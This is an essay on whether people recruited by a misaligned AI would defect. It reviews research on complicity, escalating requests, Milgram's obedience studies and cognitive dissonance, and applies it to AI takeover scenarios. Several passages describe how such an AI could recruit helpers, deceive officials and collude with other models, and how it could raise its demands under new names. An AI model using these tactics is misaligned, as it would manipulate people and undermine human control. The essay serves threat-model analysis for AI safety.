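# Complicity, sunk costs and escalating commitment: what keeps recruited allies from defecting

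## Allies, complicity and defection

Complicity means sharing the blame for a wrong by having taken part in it. A common belief about gangs, rebel armies and spy services is that a recruit who has committed a crime for the cause will find it harder to leave than one who has only cheered it on. The same idea now comes up in discussions of advanced AI. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might gain power partly through people who helped it, some of whom would have broken the law in doing so. Could anyone get them to defect afterwards?

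An ally is anyone who acts for a cause or on behalf of another party (the principal), whether out of belief, for pay, under threat or unknowingly. The handler is the human or AI who gives the ally tasks. No AI has taken power, so nobody has observed whether the allies of such an AI stay or defect. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from people who served human causes, such as former guerrillas and paramilitaries. Some of it applies to AI handlers better than the rest.

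### What allies supply

AI systems run on hardware that people own, guard and repair, so scenarios in which AI systems take control often include human helpers, at least early on. Helpers can do physical work, such as carrying a parcel or repairing a generator. Employees of a company or ministry can use their passwords to open systems that the AI would otherwise have to break into. Helpers can also handle money and property. If a person opens the bank account and signs the lease for a data centre that an AI controls, the data centre belongs to a human on paper, and the authorities have little reason to look at it. Officials can provide political cover by delaying an inquiry, as can a government that has made a deal with the AI systems and shields them.

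A sceptical assessment of whether AI could cause human extinction concluded that the AI would need human helpers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to determine whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. His Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, reports that the team judged this very hard but possible. The AI would have to have extinction as its objective, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating after humans were gone. It would fail if it lacked any one of these. Extinction is a much higher bar than takeover. An AI that meant to rule over living people would still need helpers, though it would not need to be able to operate without humans.

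### How long allies would matter

The main reason to think an AI might need human allies only briefly comes from research on human coups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that took over their jobs would remove that check, and Forethought argues that a new ruler could then replace everyone, including the close allies who had made the coup possible. Forethought is mainly worried about a human leader with obedient machines, but a misaligned AI with good enough robots could also replace its allies. It would also face less risk of exposure, because an automated weapons programme has no employees who might blow the whistle.

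Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the writer Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon that point might come. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* sets out their forecasts of when "self-sufficient AI" might arrive, which Cotra defines as AI systems joined to enough mines, factories, power plants and robots that they could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement is about robots' bodies. Cotra thinks humanoid robots mainly lack good enough brains, which are improving fast, while Lee points to hands that cannot match human touch and machines that break down after days of use. Lee also doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge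 of, say, the thousands of people in Taiwan who each know the settings of one particular chip-making machine. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that the systems will work it out by trial and error.

They agree more about the period in between. Both can imagine an AI that makes all the high-level decisions while people wearing head cameras and earpieces follow its instructions and do the work robots cannot. Lee expects this to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything a person can at a reasonable cost. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because sites such as a mine in Chile need people there. The number matters a good deal for defection. The AI could hand-pick a few thousand devotees, though losing even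 a handful of important ones would hurt it. It could not find tens of millions of people who were all devotees, and Lee said he hoped people would not put up with such an arrangement.

The loyalty of allies matters most after an AI can recruit people and before it can manage without them. On Cotra's forecast, that period may be a matter of years. Even then, the AI might need only a few allies for some purposes. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. An ally who expects to be replaced may also have a personal reason to leave.

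### Four kinds of ally

Someone can help a misaligned AI without knowing it, and so without ever choosing to join it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, imagines a busy politician whose AI adviser reports that a trusted human aide is secretly undermining them. The chief of staff has noticed that the aide is often away, a think tank has published graphs that make the aide's past advice look poor, and constituents are writing in to demand the opposite of what the aide recommends. The same AI is behind nearly all of this. The politician also remembers ignoring one of its warnings, about an infrastructure bill, and then paying $40 million for emergency repairs. It is sensible for the politician to believe the AI, and on most days doing so would be right. The scenario is hypothetical and assumes the worst case, in which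 the AI tries hard to deceive, other models collude with it, and there are no countermeasures. The essay explains how an official could serve a misaligned AI in good faith, but leaves open how often that would happen.

A person can unwittingly help an AI while knowing that they are committing a crime. Forethought considers plotters who stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal to them. The coup succeeds for a while, until the AI systems take power for themselves. The plotters would have been duped, but they would still be guilty of a coup they chose to stage.

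Paid allies know there is a job and a fee, but may know nothing about who is behind it. Recruiting them requires no new technology, since AI agents already hire people online for errands. Pay may not buy much loyalty, because someone who came for the money can leave when the risk rises or the money stops, unless they have since gained another reason to stay.

Research on armed groups draws a similar distinction between coerced and convinced members. *Why People Enter and Embrace Violent Groups* separates compliance, where powerful people pressure someone into joining, from internalisation, where the person joins because the group seems to match who they already are. The study looked for both in former members of Islamist radical groups and of the Tamil Tigers, the separatist army that fought the government of Sri Lanka. Former Tigers gave reasons of both sorts. The Islamists had mostly joined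 from conviction, and when someone had pressed them to join, it was usually a charismatic persuader, whereas the Tigers had often used force. People gave these accounts of their own motives after leaving, and someone facing blame has an interest in remembering coercion. Even so, the accounts suggest that one organisation can hold more than one kind of ally.

A person can also become a different kind of ally over time. A courier who took a job for the fee may learn what was in the parcel and carry on because the handler threatens to report them. An official who acted on false advice may discover the truth but keep quiet to protect their career, and from then on they are helping knowingly.

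### Stopping and changing sides

An ally can defect in a weak sense, by ceasing to help, or in a strong sense, by helping the other side, such as by naming the handler, handing over messages or giving evidence in court. If an ally only stops helping, the handler loses one helper and may be able to pay a replacement within the week. Strong defection can do more damage because it can expose accounts, buildings and other allies. It is also far more dangerous for the ally, because it usually means admitting to the crime.

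Much of what researchers know about defection concerns the weak sense, quitting a group. *Dedicated to the Cause*, a study of armed militants, collects the reasons earlier research found for people quitting clandestine groups, including prison, burnout, changes in the family, disillusionment with the ideology or the group's direction, fear of being caught, and a growing belief that violence does not work. Hardly any of these gives a person a reason to help the police, since someone who is burnt out, for example, may only want to go home.

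Giving up violence need not be defection. *Staying Engaged in Terrorism* draws on interviews with former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland, some of whom had kept up their activism for decades, through the conflict and into the peace. One former member of the Ulster Defence Association, a loyalist armed group, said that after prison he could have sat at home telling his grandchildren about the war. Instead he went into politics to confront Sinn Fein, the opposing republican party. He was still pursuing the same cause by different methods, and told the interviewer, "I'm a loyalist." The study attributes this persistence above all to an identity that filled a person's whole life. Since the interviews were with people who had stayed, we cannot learn from them how many others had felt the same and left.

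Even weak defection would help a misaligned AI's opponents while the AI depends on people. Strong defection would help them much more when they need to find out what the AI controls.

### Two classes of lock

A lock is anything about an ally's past acts for a cause that makes it harder to leave. Inner locks change what the person believes or feels. Someone who has done something ugly may come to think it was justified, feel that stopping now would waste all they have given, or identify so closely with the group that leaving would feel like losing part of themselves. Outer locks change the consequences of leaving. The person may no longer believe in the cause at all, but stay because they would face prison, because their handler has a compromising recording, or because their comrades kill deserters.

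Sunk costs are a psychological barrier to defection: they hold allies only through how they think about what they have already spent. That money or time is gone whether they stay or leave, so it doesn't change the consequences of leaving, whereas a recording of a crime does.

If a prosecutor offered immunity and the allies fully believed the offer, those who had stayed only because they feared prison would have reason to come forward, while those who thought the crime was right would not. Before the offer, the two groups may have behaved identically for years. An ally's reason for staying therefore matters, but we can infer little about it from the fact that they stay.

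Some effects of a crime fall into both classes. Littman and Paluck, in *The Cycle of Violence* (2015), a review of research on why ordinary people harm others for a group, argue that violence strengthens a person's identification with the group in two ways. The person looks for a justification and concludes that the group must matter a great deal if they were willing to hurt people for it. They also withdraw from family and friends outside the group, whom they expect to be horrified. The justification is an inner lock. The withdrawal begins as one, because the fear of rejection may be imaginary, but after enough years of silence the person may really have nobody to go back to.

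*Dedicated to the Cause* includes fear of being caught among the reasons people leave, but the same fear is also an obvious reason for an offender to stay hidden among friends. Its effect probably depends largely on timing, since leaving before a serious crime lowers the risk of prison and leaving afterwards may raise it.

At first, neither kind of pressure keeps an unwitting ally from defecting. Both can begin when the ally discovers their role and has to face what they have done and how a court might judge it.

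### Selection and causation

The evidence on each of these mechanisms has the same weakness. People who commit crimes for a cause may have been more committed to it beforehand, so their loyalty afterward does not show that the crime caused it.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A rebel army has a hundred recruits, half of them keen and half lukewarm. Whatever they do in the war, 90 per cent of the keen recruits and 30 per cent of the lukewarm ones will stay. The commanders prefer people they can rely on, so they choose forty keen recruits and ten lukewarm ones to commit violent crimes. Of the fifty who commit crimes, 39 stay (36 keen and 3 lukewarm), which is 78 per cent. Of the fifty who do not, 21 stay (9 keen and 12 lukewarm), which is 42 per cent. A survey would show a gap of 36 percentage points even though committing crimes has no effect on loyalty. An AI handler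 that kept its serious tasks for its most eager helpers would produce the same pattern.

*Disarming Ex-Combatants' Minds*, a paper on reintegrating former fighters in Colombia, cites a study of 204 men from several armed groups, interviewed in Goma, in eastern Congo. The volunteers had committed more violent acts than the forced recruits and scored higher on a scale of appetitive aggression, which measures enjoyment of violence. Comparing heavy perpetrators with light ones in such a sample therefore partly means comparing volunteers with conscripts. Among the forced recruits, those who had committed more violence had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The study found no such link among the volunteers, so the psychological effect of committing violence may depend on how a person came to commit it.

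Littman and Paluck describe two attempts to get round the selection problem, both using Littman's survey data on former fighters. In Liberia, those who had committed more violence identified more strongly with their group, even after Littman controlled for their motives for joining, time in the group, rank and exposure to other violence. These controls rule out the simplest selection explanation, but not differences in zeal that the survey did not measure. Littman and Paluck also think that identification leads to violence as well as the reverse.

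The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in Uganda, offered a stricter test because it had abducted nearly all its members, so few could have joined out of enthusiasm. Again, the more violent members identified more with the group, although some captives may have taken to the life more readily and committed more violence for that reason. The most telling comparison is between people the rebels forced to harm their own relatives and friends and those they did not. Littman argues that this happened to people almost at random, regardless of what they were like. Those forced to do it reported identifying more strongly with the rebels, and Littman and Paluck call the relationship plausibly causal.

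In a laboratory, experimenters can assign the harmful act. Martens and colleagues, in experiments that Littman and Paluck also review, had participants drop insects into what looked like a working grinder but secretly left the insects unharmed. They randomly assigned participants to kill one insect or five in a practice round. Those assigned five went on to kill more when they could set their own pace, though only if they believed the killing was real. Because the assignment was random, prior enthusiasm cannot explain the difference. But the experiment measured further killing a few minutes later, and the participants had no cause to be loyal to.

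I would put most weight on the Ugandan result, but it has limits. It measures a feeling, how strongly people identified with the group, and everyone surveyed was a former fighter, so all of them had eventually got out. It also concerns captives, whose position is much closer to that of a coerced ally than to that of someone who believed in the cause and chose the crime. For believers, the evidence is still mostly similar to the Liberian evidence.

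## Small first tasks and rising demands

The Lord's Resistance Army could force its captives to commit terrible acts. A handler who cannot force anyone has to get recruits to agree, and may start by asking for something small. A recruit might photograph a building for a stranger, then deliver a parcel, and a month later set fire to a van, which he would have refused to do at the start. Handlers have given Ukrainian teenagers similar sequences of tasks by text message. The best-known psychological idea behind such a sequence is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one.

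### Freedman and Fraser's two experiments

The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic evidence in 1966, from two experiments in California. In the first, a caller asked housewives to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list every household product they owned. Of the women he had never called before, 22 per cent agreed. He had called three other groups a few days earlier. Among women who had answered some questions about soap in that first call, 53 per cent agreed to the visit. The figure was 33 per cent for women who had agreed to answer questions but were not asked any, and 28 per cent for those to whom he had only introduced himself. Most of the effect therefore came from having done something for the caller, and knowing him made little difference.

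In the second experiment, a researcher asked householders to put up a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" in front of the house. Only 17 per cent of those who had received no earlier request agreed. About two weeks earlier, a different person had visited the others and asked them either to display a tiny sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Of those asked to display the tiny safe-driving sign, 76 per cent accepted the large one, compared with between 47 and 48 per cent for each of the other three requests. A small earlier request apparently made people more willing to accept the large sign, even when the earlier request came from a different person and concerned a different subject.

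### How large the effect is

Later experiments showed a much smaller effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon pooled them in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) and found a correlation of .17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, even under optimal conditions. Freedman and Fraser's figures give correlations of about .32 for the household inventory and .59 for the most successful version of the sign experiment. With a correlation of .17, acceptance of the large sign would have risen from 17 per cent to about 31 per cent, rather than to the 76 per cent they observed.

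An experiment with 36 people in each group, like the inventory experiment, would fail to detect an effect this small about seven times in ten. This may partly explain why a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine had mixed results. According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013, when people were generally less willing to comply than before. The paper also reports that nobody has since found an effect as large as the original.

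Dillard and his co-authors also found that the technique works only when the topic is prosocial, such as road safety or a charity, so it is risky to apply the findings to crime. A recruit who believes in the cause may see sabotage as a kind of public service, but someone who does odd jobs for a stranger probably does not. Doing someone a favour first is a related technique with a similar limit. It makes the person more likely to grant a favour in return, but Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, notes that it generally fails when the request would breach their moral standards or put them at risk.

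### Why a first request might work

The usual explanation is self-perception. People partly learn what they are like from what they do, so a woman who signs a petition concludes that she is someone who helps with such things, and she acts accordingly at the next request. This would explain why the effect carried over to a new topic and a new requester. But it also implies that a more demanding first task should have a larger effect, because it reveals more about the person, and Dillard and his co-authors did not find this. The psychologist Dolinski found that people ordinarily receive several requests a day and grant only some of them, so it is hard to see why one more petition would change anyone's view of themselves. More directly, in two experiments researchers changed how helpful people rated themselves, but the ratings did not predict who would agree to the larger request.

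People who have said yes may also dislike going back on it. Car dealers exploit this by agreeing a good price and then claiming to find an error that raises it. The Macmillan chapter describes an experiment on the same trick by Robert Cialdini and colleagues. When they told students at the outset that a study would start at seven in the morning, 24 per cent signed up. When they mentioned the time only after students had said yes, 56 per cent signed up, and nearly all of them came. People tend to back out if somebody else reveals the worse terms, whereas the foot-in-the-door effect can survive a change of requester, so a wish to keep one's word to a particular person cannot fully explain that effect. The wish to be consistent also varies between people. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) links a strong preference for consistency to a larger effect,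 and describes a reversed effect in which the first request makes people less likely to agree to the next.

Recruits might also lose their sense of what is normal. After ten deliveries, an eleventh with a heavier bag seems ordinary, because the recruit compares it with the tenth rather than with life before the job. Freedman and Fraser's experiments can hardly test this, since they involved only two requests, one trivial and one very large.

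Jerry Burger reviewed the field in 1999 and concluded that a first request sets off several processes at once, some of which make people less willing to help. The effect is most dependable when people have carried out the small task, when someone tells them how helpful they are, and when the second task continues the first. It can vanish or reverse when people learn that most others refuse, or when the same person comes straight back for more. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied whether the second request came at once or two days later, and whether it came from the same person or a different one. People agreed more often than a control group in every condition except the one where the same person asked again immediately. A handler could get round this by waiting a couple of days or by sending the next request under another name, which would take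 an AI almost no effort.

### When the first task is paid

Many recruits work for money, and money seems to weaken the effect. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, asked people to sign a petition about homelessness and paid some of them a dollar. Two days later, the researchers asked for help with a food drive. According to the Macmillan chapter, 32 per cent of people who had received no earlier request volunteered, compared with 51 per cent of those who had signed without pay. Those who had signed for a dollar were no more willing than people who had not signed, and were less likely than the unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic. They could attribute their signing to the dollar, so they had no need to conclude that they cared about homelessness. Across earlier experiments, Dillard and his co-authors had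 found that the effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive.

If this carries over to recruits, a courier who delivers a parcel for $200 is not much more likely to do something worse for free. He may still do something worse for $2,000, but mainly for the fee. I would not rely on this too heavily, because the experiment involved a single dollar and two charitable requests. A courier who makes paid deliveries for months may get used to the work and come to depend on the income.

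### Milgram's thirty switches

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are closer to a recruit's situation, because the demands rose in many steps and participants believed they were hurting someone. An experimenter told each participant to act as a "teacher" and give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test. The learner was working with Milgram and received no shocks. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the teacher had to move up one switch after each mistake. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, reported that 26 of the 40 participants continued to 450 volts and 14 stopped earlier.

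*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) summarises the stepwise explanation of these results. The first switch is more like a signal that the learner has made a mistake than a way of causing pain. Each later switch is only slightly stronger than the one before, so someone who has pressed one has little reason to refuse the next. A participant who had pressed the 195-volt switch would need a new reason to refuse the one at 210 volts.

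The refusals fit this explanation only partly. In the first version, the learner did not protest until he pounded on the wall at 300 volts, and Macmillan's table of the results shows that nobody refused before then. In a later version, the learner mentioned a heart condition and began protesting at 150 volts, but full obedience was again 65 per cent, according to Macmillan's *Milgram's follow-up obedience experiment*. Milgram recalled in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists had expected most people to stop by 150 volts and only 4 per cent to reach 300.

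The psychiatrists greatly overestimated how many people would stop at 150 volts, but they were right that it was an important point. Dominic Packer's *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* pools eight of the experiments, and in all eight people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. His growing cries of pain had no comparable effect. This suggests that people did not treat the scale as a series of equal steps. Many of those who refused did so when a man who had volunteered now wanted to leave, which was a change in more than the voltage. The equivalent for a recruit might be learning that someone lives in the building he has agreed to burn.

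Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, relied on this turning point to repeat the experiment without putting people through all of it. He tested 70 adults only up to 150 volts and found them only slightly less obedient than Milgram's participants had been up to there. He chose that limit because 79 per cent of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts had gone on to the end. In a group of 40 with 26 fully obedient, that means about seven people stopped by 150 volts and another seven in the next twenty switches. The 79 per cent doesn't show that passing 150 volts commits people to continuing, because the less obedient people had already dropped out by then and the rest might have gone on anyway. Surveys of former fighters have the same selection problem.

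### Small steps or shared purpose

Milgram varied many features of the experiment but kept the same scale of shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with a total of 740 participants, of whom 43.6 per cent went to the maximum. Nearly all the versions raised the shocks in small steps, so the steps cannot explain why obedience was high in some and low in others. They might still have raised obedience in every version that used them, but Milgram never tested this by running a version in which the experimenter asked for 450 volts at the start.

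In The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, the same team reports that obedience depended most on whether the experimenter directed the teacher to keep raising the voltage. When teachers could choose the level, very few reached the maximum. So small steps alone were not enough to get most people there; someone had to keep telling them to go higher. People also obeyed less when the experimenters disagreed with each other.

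Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that Milgram's participants continued because they believed in the project. In their view, participants who identified with science, and with the experimenter as its representative, carried on, while those who identified with the learner as a fellow member of the public refused. In an early test of this idea, described in *Shock Treatment*, observers read Milgram's descriptions of the different versions of his experiment and estimated how far each would lead people to identify with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where they expected more identification with the experimenter. As the paper acknowledges, these estimates were made decades later, and Milgram never measured identification.

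Haslam and Reicher also point to the scripted prompts the experimenter used when participants hesitated. The first three were requests or suggestions and generally worked. The fourth told participants they had no choice, and they always refused. People who wanted to help science might well respond this way, but people who simply obeyed orders should have responded best to the fourth prompt. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority can feel like an order, and that the fourth prompt contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave at any time.

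Grzyb and Dolinski have other objections to Haslam and Reicher's theory. Participants were visibly distressed and often needed prompting, which is odd behaviour for willing followers. In one much-cited version, experts judged that people would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet obedience was among the highest. They also cite recent research in which people were just as obedient when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test as when they thought it was science. I find this the most damaging point, since it removes the scientific purpose that was supposed to motivate participants. The one version that doesn't fit does less harm to a correlation across many versions.

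Grzyb and Dolinski favour Milgram's own explanation, that people in such a situation come to see themselves as instruments of the authority and stop feeling fully responsible. To test it, they had some participants teach the learner the material before examining him, which should make them feel partly responsible for his mistakes. In this group, 9 of 40 refused to go as far as 150 volts, compared with 4 of the 40 who only examined him. The experimenter had to prompt the teachers significantly more often, but the difference in refusals was not statistically significant, so the support for Milgram's explanation is fairly weak.

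A simpler possibility is that people dread confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which an average of 55 per cent of participants completed the experiment when stopping meant openly defying the experimenter, and 11 per cent when it did not. *Meta-Milgram* also found that obedience depended partly on the distance between teacher and experimenter. A handler who works only through messages would therefore be at a disadvantage, because a recruit can refuse a text message by not answering it. Such a handler would probably depend more on pay, threats or belief in the cause.

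### Dishonesty that grows

David Welsh and colleagues made the comparison missing from Milgram's work in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), using cheating instead of shocks. They gave some people opportunities to cheat that grew step by step, and gave others a large opportunity suddenly. The first group cheated more. Welsh and colleagues attributed this to moral disengagement, in which people make excuses that let them stop applying their own standards to their actions. Of the experiments described so far, this one gives the most direct reason to think that small steps matter in themselves.

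*Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* summarises a 2016 experiment in which Neil Garrett and colleagues asked people to estimate how much money was in pictures of jars of pennies. In some rounds, people gained by giving a false estimate. Their self-serving lies grew during the experiment, while activity fell in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. A drop in activity from one round to the next predicted a bigger lie in the round after. This fits the idea that discomfort fades with repetition, so the next lie feels no worse than the last. However, brain activity is an indirect measure of discomfort, and the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt.

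Garrett's participants lied more without being told to, whereas Milgram's rarely gave the maximum shock unless someone directed them to. The liars stood to gain and heard no victim screaming. A recruit's fraud may therefore be easier for handlers to escalate without pressure than his violence. For example, an accountant who hides payments for an AI could go from small sums to large ones unprompted, provided that he profits and never meets anyone he has harmed.

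### Reaching a serious act and staying afterwards

Gradual demands plausibly explain how someone reaches an act they would have refused at the start, especially when a handler keeps directing them or they profit from each step. But the experiments measured whether people complied with the next request, minutes or at most a couple of weeks later. Milgram's participants went home when the session ended, and he did not measure whether those who had gone up to 450 volts felt any loyalty to the laboratory.

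It is also doubtful that small steps could hold anyone for long. They are supposed to work because no single step feels like the moment to stop, but after a fire in which someone has died, the recruit knows exactly what he has done and has an obvious point at which to quit. Many useful allies also never face rising demands. A guard who lets the same people through the same gate every week does nothing worse in the tenth month than in the second, so if he stays after losing faith in the cause, rising demands cannot be the reason.

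## Justifying what one has already done

A man who has set fire to a van for a stranger cannot undo it, but he can change his mind about whether it was wrong. If he decides that the owner deserved it, or that the cause was worth a fire, he has a new reason to carry on. This kind of self-justification would be an internal barrier to defecting.

### Dissonance and its relief

In 1957 the social psychologist Leon Festinger gave the best-known account of how this might happen. People feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts contradict each other, and they look for a way to end the discomfort, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance. The man with the van thinks of himself as someone who does not hurt people, but he knows that he has destroyed a plumber's livelihood. He cannot change what he did, and giving up his good opinion of himself is harder than adding a belief that makes the two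 thoughts fit, such as that the plumber was helping the enemy. He ends up thinking better of the cause because of what he did for it.

Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues write in *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter, that people can reduce dissonance in several ways but researchers have mostly studied attitude change. The man could also tell himself that the van hardly matters, which might relieve his dissonance just as well without making him more loyal to the cause.

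Festinger and James Carlsmith published the classic test in 1959. Students at Stanford spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs in a board. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Those who had told no lie averaged −0.45, those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35. On Festinger's account, $20 was reason enough for a small lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 could feel better only by deciding that they had more or less told the truth.

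If the result holds for recruits, paying them well makes them believe less in the cause than paying them little, because they can attribute their crimes to the fee. The petition signers who became no more helpful after receiving a dollar fit the same idea, though for them a dollar was enough to justify signing. Presumably signing a petition takes less justification than telling a lie, and setting a fire takes much more than either. But Festinger and Carlsmith had only 20 students in each group, and later researchers rarely had more.

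### The replication

Most later experiments varied the students' freedom to refuse instead of their pay. In the usual version, called induced compliance, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may decline and tells the others to start. Students who feel free to decline cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and shift their opinions further towards the essay's position.

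Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based the design on Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment about banning alcohol on campus, which found a very large effect with ten students per group. They recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. Two groups wrote an essay, which in nearly every laboratory argued for higher tuition fees. The researchers reminded one of these groups that they could refuse and instructed the other to write it. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for a university committee to look into.

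Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline than those under instruction (6.5 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale). But support for higher fees rose about equally in both groups, by 1.00 on another nine-point scale among students who received the reminder and by 0.97 among those under instruction. With so many participants, Vaidis and colleagues could rule out an effect of choice larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Earlier reviews had estimated the effect at five to eight times that.

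The other comparison did show a difference. Students who suggested topics became only 0.47 points more favourable to higher fees, about half as much as those who argued for them. Writing the essay therefore seems to have moved opinion by roughly half a point. The writers still averaged 2.6 out of 9, so they remained firmly opposed to higher fees.

The missing effect of choice damages the theory because choice was supposed to separate dissonance from simpler explanations. One of these is self-persuasion. People who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find some of them convincing, whether or not they were free to refuse. If only the free writers had shifted, self-persuasion alone could not have explained it, since both groups produced the same kind of arguments. Without that difference, self-persuasion can explain the main result without relief from discomfort.

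Acting against one's own view still moves that view a little. Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* quotes Sleegers as saying that this tends to support the core of the theory, which was originally about inconsistency and only later about choice. The evidence on the students' feelings is mixed. Those who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who suggested topics. But among those who freely argued for higher fees, the ones who felt worst ended up least favourable to the increase, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort had driven the change. Perhaps the students with the strongest objections felt worse and changed their views less.

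The experiment did not test payment, so it does not directly address Festinger and Carlsmith's own result. But that result rests on the same reasoning, with money rather than an order as the excuse. For allies, the most interesting prediction to fail is that people who act freely will justify the act and people who act under orders will not. The replication gives no reason to expect that difference, at least for acts as mild as writing an essay.

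### Objections and replies

The dissonance researchers Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students instructed to write their essays had not felt very constrained. Their average rating of 4.4 is close to the middle of the scale, so they too may have had something to justify. The Harmon-Joneses also blamed the pandemic, the length of the essays and an unrelated task the students did first. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, and found that only those who felt free had brought their attitudes into line with the essay.

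*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) is a reply by members of the replication team. They found nine earlier experiments that had reported support for dissonance even though the students instructed to write had felt even freer than those in the replication. They also offered another explanation for the pattern in the reanalysis, which is that students with strong views against higher fees may have felt less free while writing and also been less likely to change their minds. They added that if a short unrelated task could abolish the effect, dissonance would hardly occur in ordinary life, where people are nearly always busy with something else.

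The critics' two main points are also hard to reconcile. If dissonance grows gradually with the feeling of freedom, as the reanalysis assumes, the large difference in felt freedom between the groups should have produced some difference in attitudes. If dissonance instead arises only above some threshold, the instructed students may all have been above it, but nobody has established where that threshold lies.

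In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the Harmon-Joneses add that Croyle and Cooper had reported two experiments in 1983 and found the effect in only one, which made their study an odd choice to repeat. They also appeal to thousands of other experiments on dissonance. But when Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier studies of essay writing, they found a median of 13.5 people per group, and none had the roughly 86 per group needed to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. Studies that small can find a modest effect only by luck, and those that miss it tend to stay unpublished, so the number of experiments is less reassuring than it sounds.

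### Painful initiations

Dissonance might also come from suffering for a group that turns out to be disappointing. In another experiment from 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited women students to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder words, and others did neither. All of them then listened to a recording of the group, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. Women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion about a fifth more highly than the rest. On the dissonance account, they had gone through embarrassment to get in and did not want to conclude that it was for nothing.

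The women might have liked the group more simply because the passages were exciting, or because they were relieved when the passages were over. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson (1966) used electric shocks instead to address these possibilities. Strong shocks made people like a dull group more when the shocks were a condition of entry, but not when they were part of an unrelated experiment.

Two studies of hazing, in which groups such as fraternities humiliate or exhaust their new members, did not clearly show the same effect. Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas (2022) followed six intakes at an American fraternity through months of hazing and found little sign that harsher treatment produced more solidarity. Hein Lodewijkx and Joseph Syroit (1997) studied a Dutch sorority, where the women who found the initiation most severe tended to feel lonely and low, and to like the group less. Real initiations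 last for weeks and new members can usually quit, whereas Aronson and Mills's volunteers went through a few unpleasant minutes before filling in a form. Hazing may still bind people in some groups, but a handler who made recruits suffer, relying on the laboratory results, could easily drive them off.

### Conscripts

Barry Staw (1974) tested the theory using the American draft lottery of 1969. Many students had joined an officer training programme to avoid being called up for Vietnam as ordinary soldiers. The lottery then gave some of them numbers so high that the army would never have called them, which removed their main reason for being in the programme. Those who had already signed a contract could not simply leave. Staw found that they came to think better of the training than cadets with unsafe numbers did, and they earned better marks in it. Because the lottery assigned the numbers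 by chance, this was not because they were keener to begin with. The study is some of the best evidence for the theory outside a laboratory, although the cadets had only wasted their time and had nothing to be ashamed of.

Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Dan Miodownik (2015) studied the effects of combat service on Israeli soldiers. The Israeli army decides who may serve in combat partly by medical ranking, which lets researchers separate the effect of combat from the wish to fight. Combat service made men more hostile to the other side and less willing to compromise, and this carried over into how they voted. These changes could have come from soldiers justifying what they had done, or from losing friends or coming under fire, and the study's results don't show which.

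### A prophecy that failed

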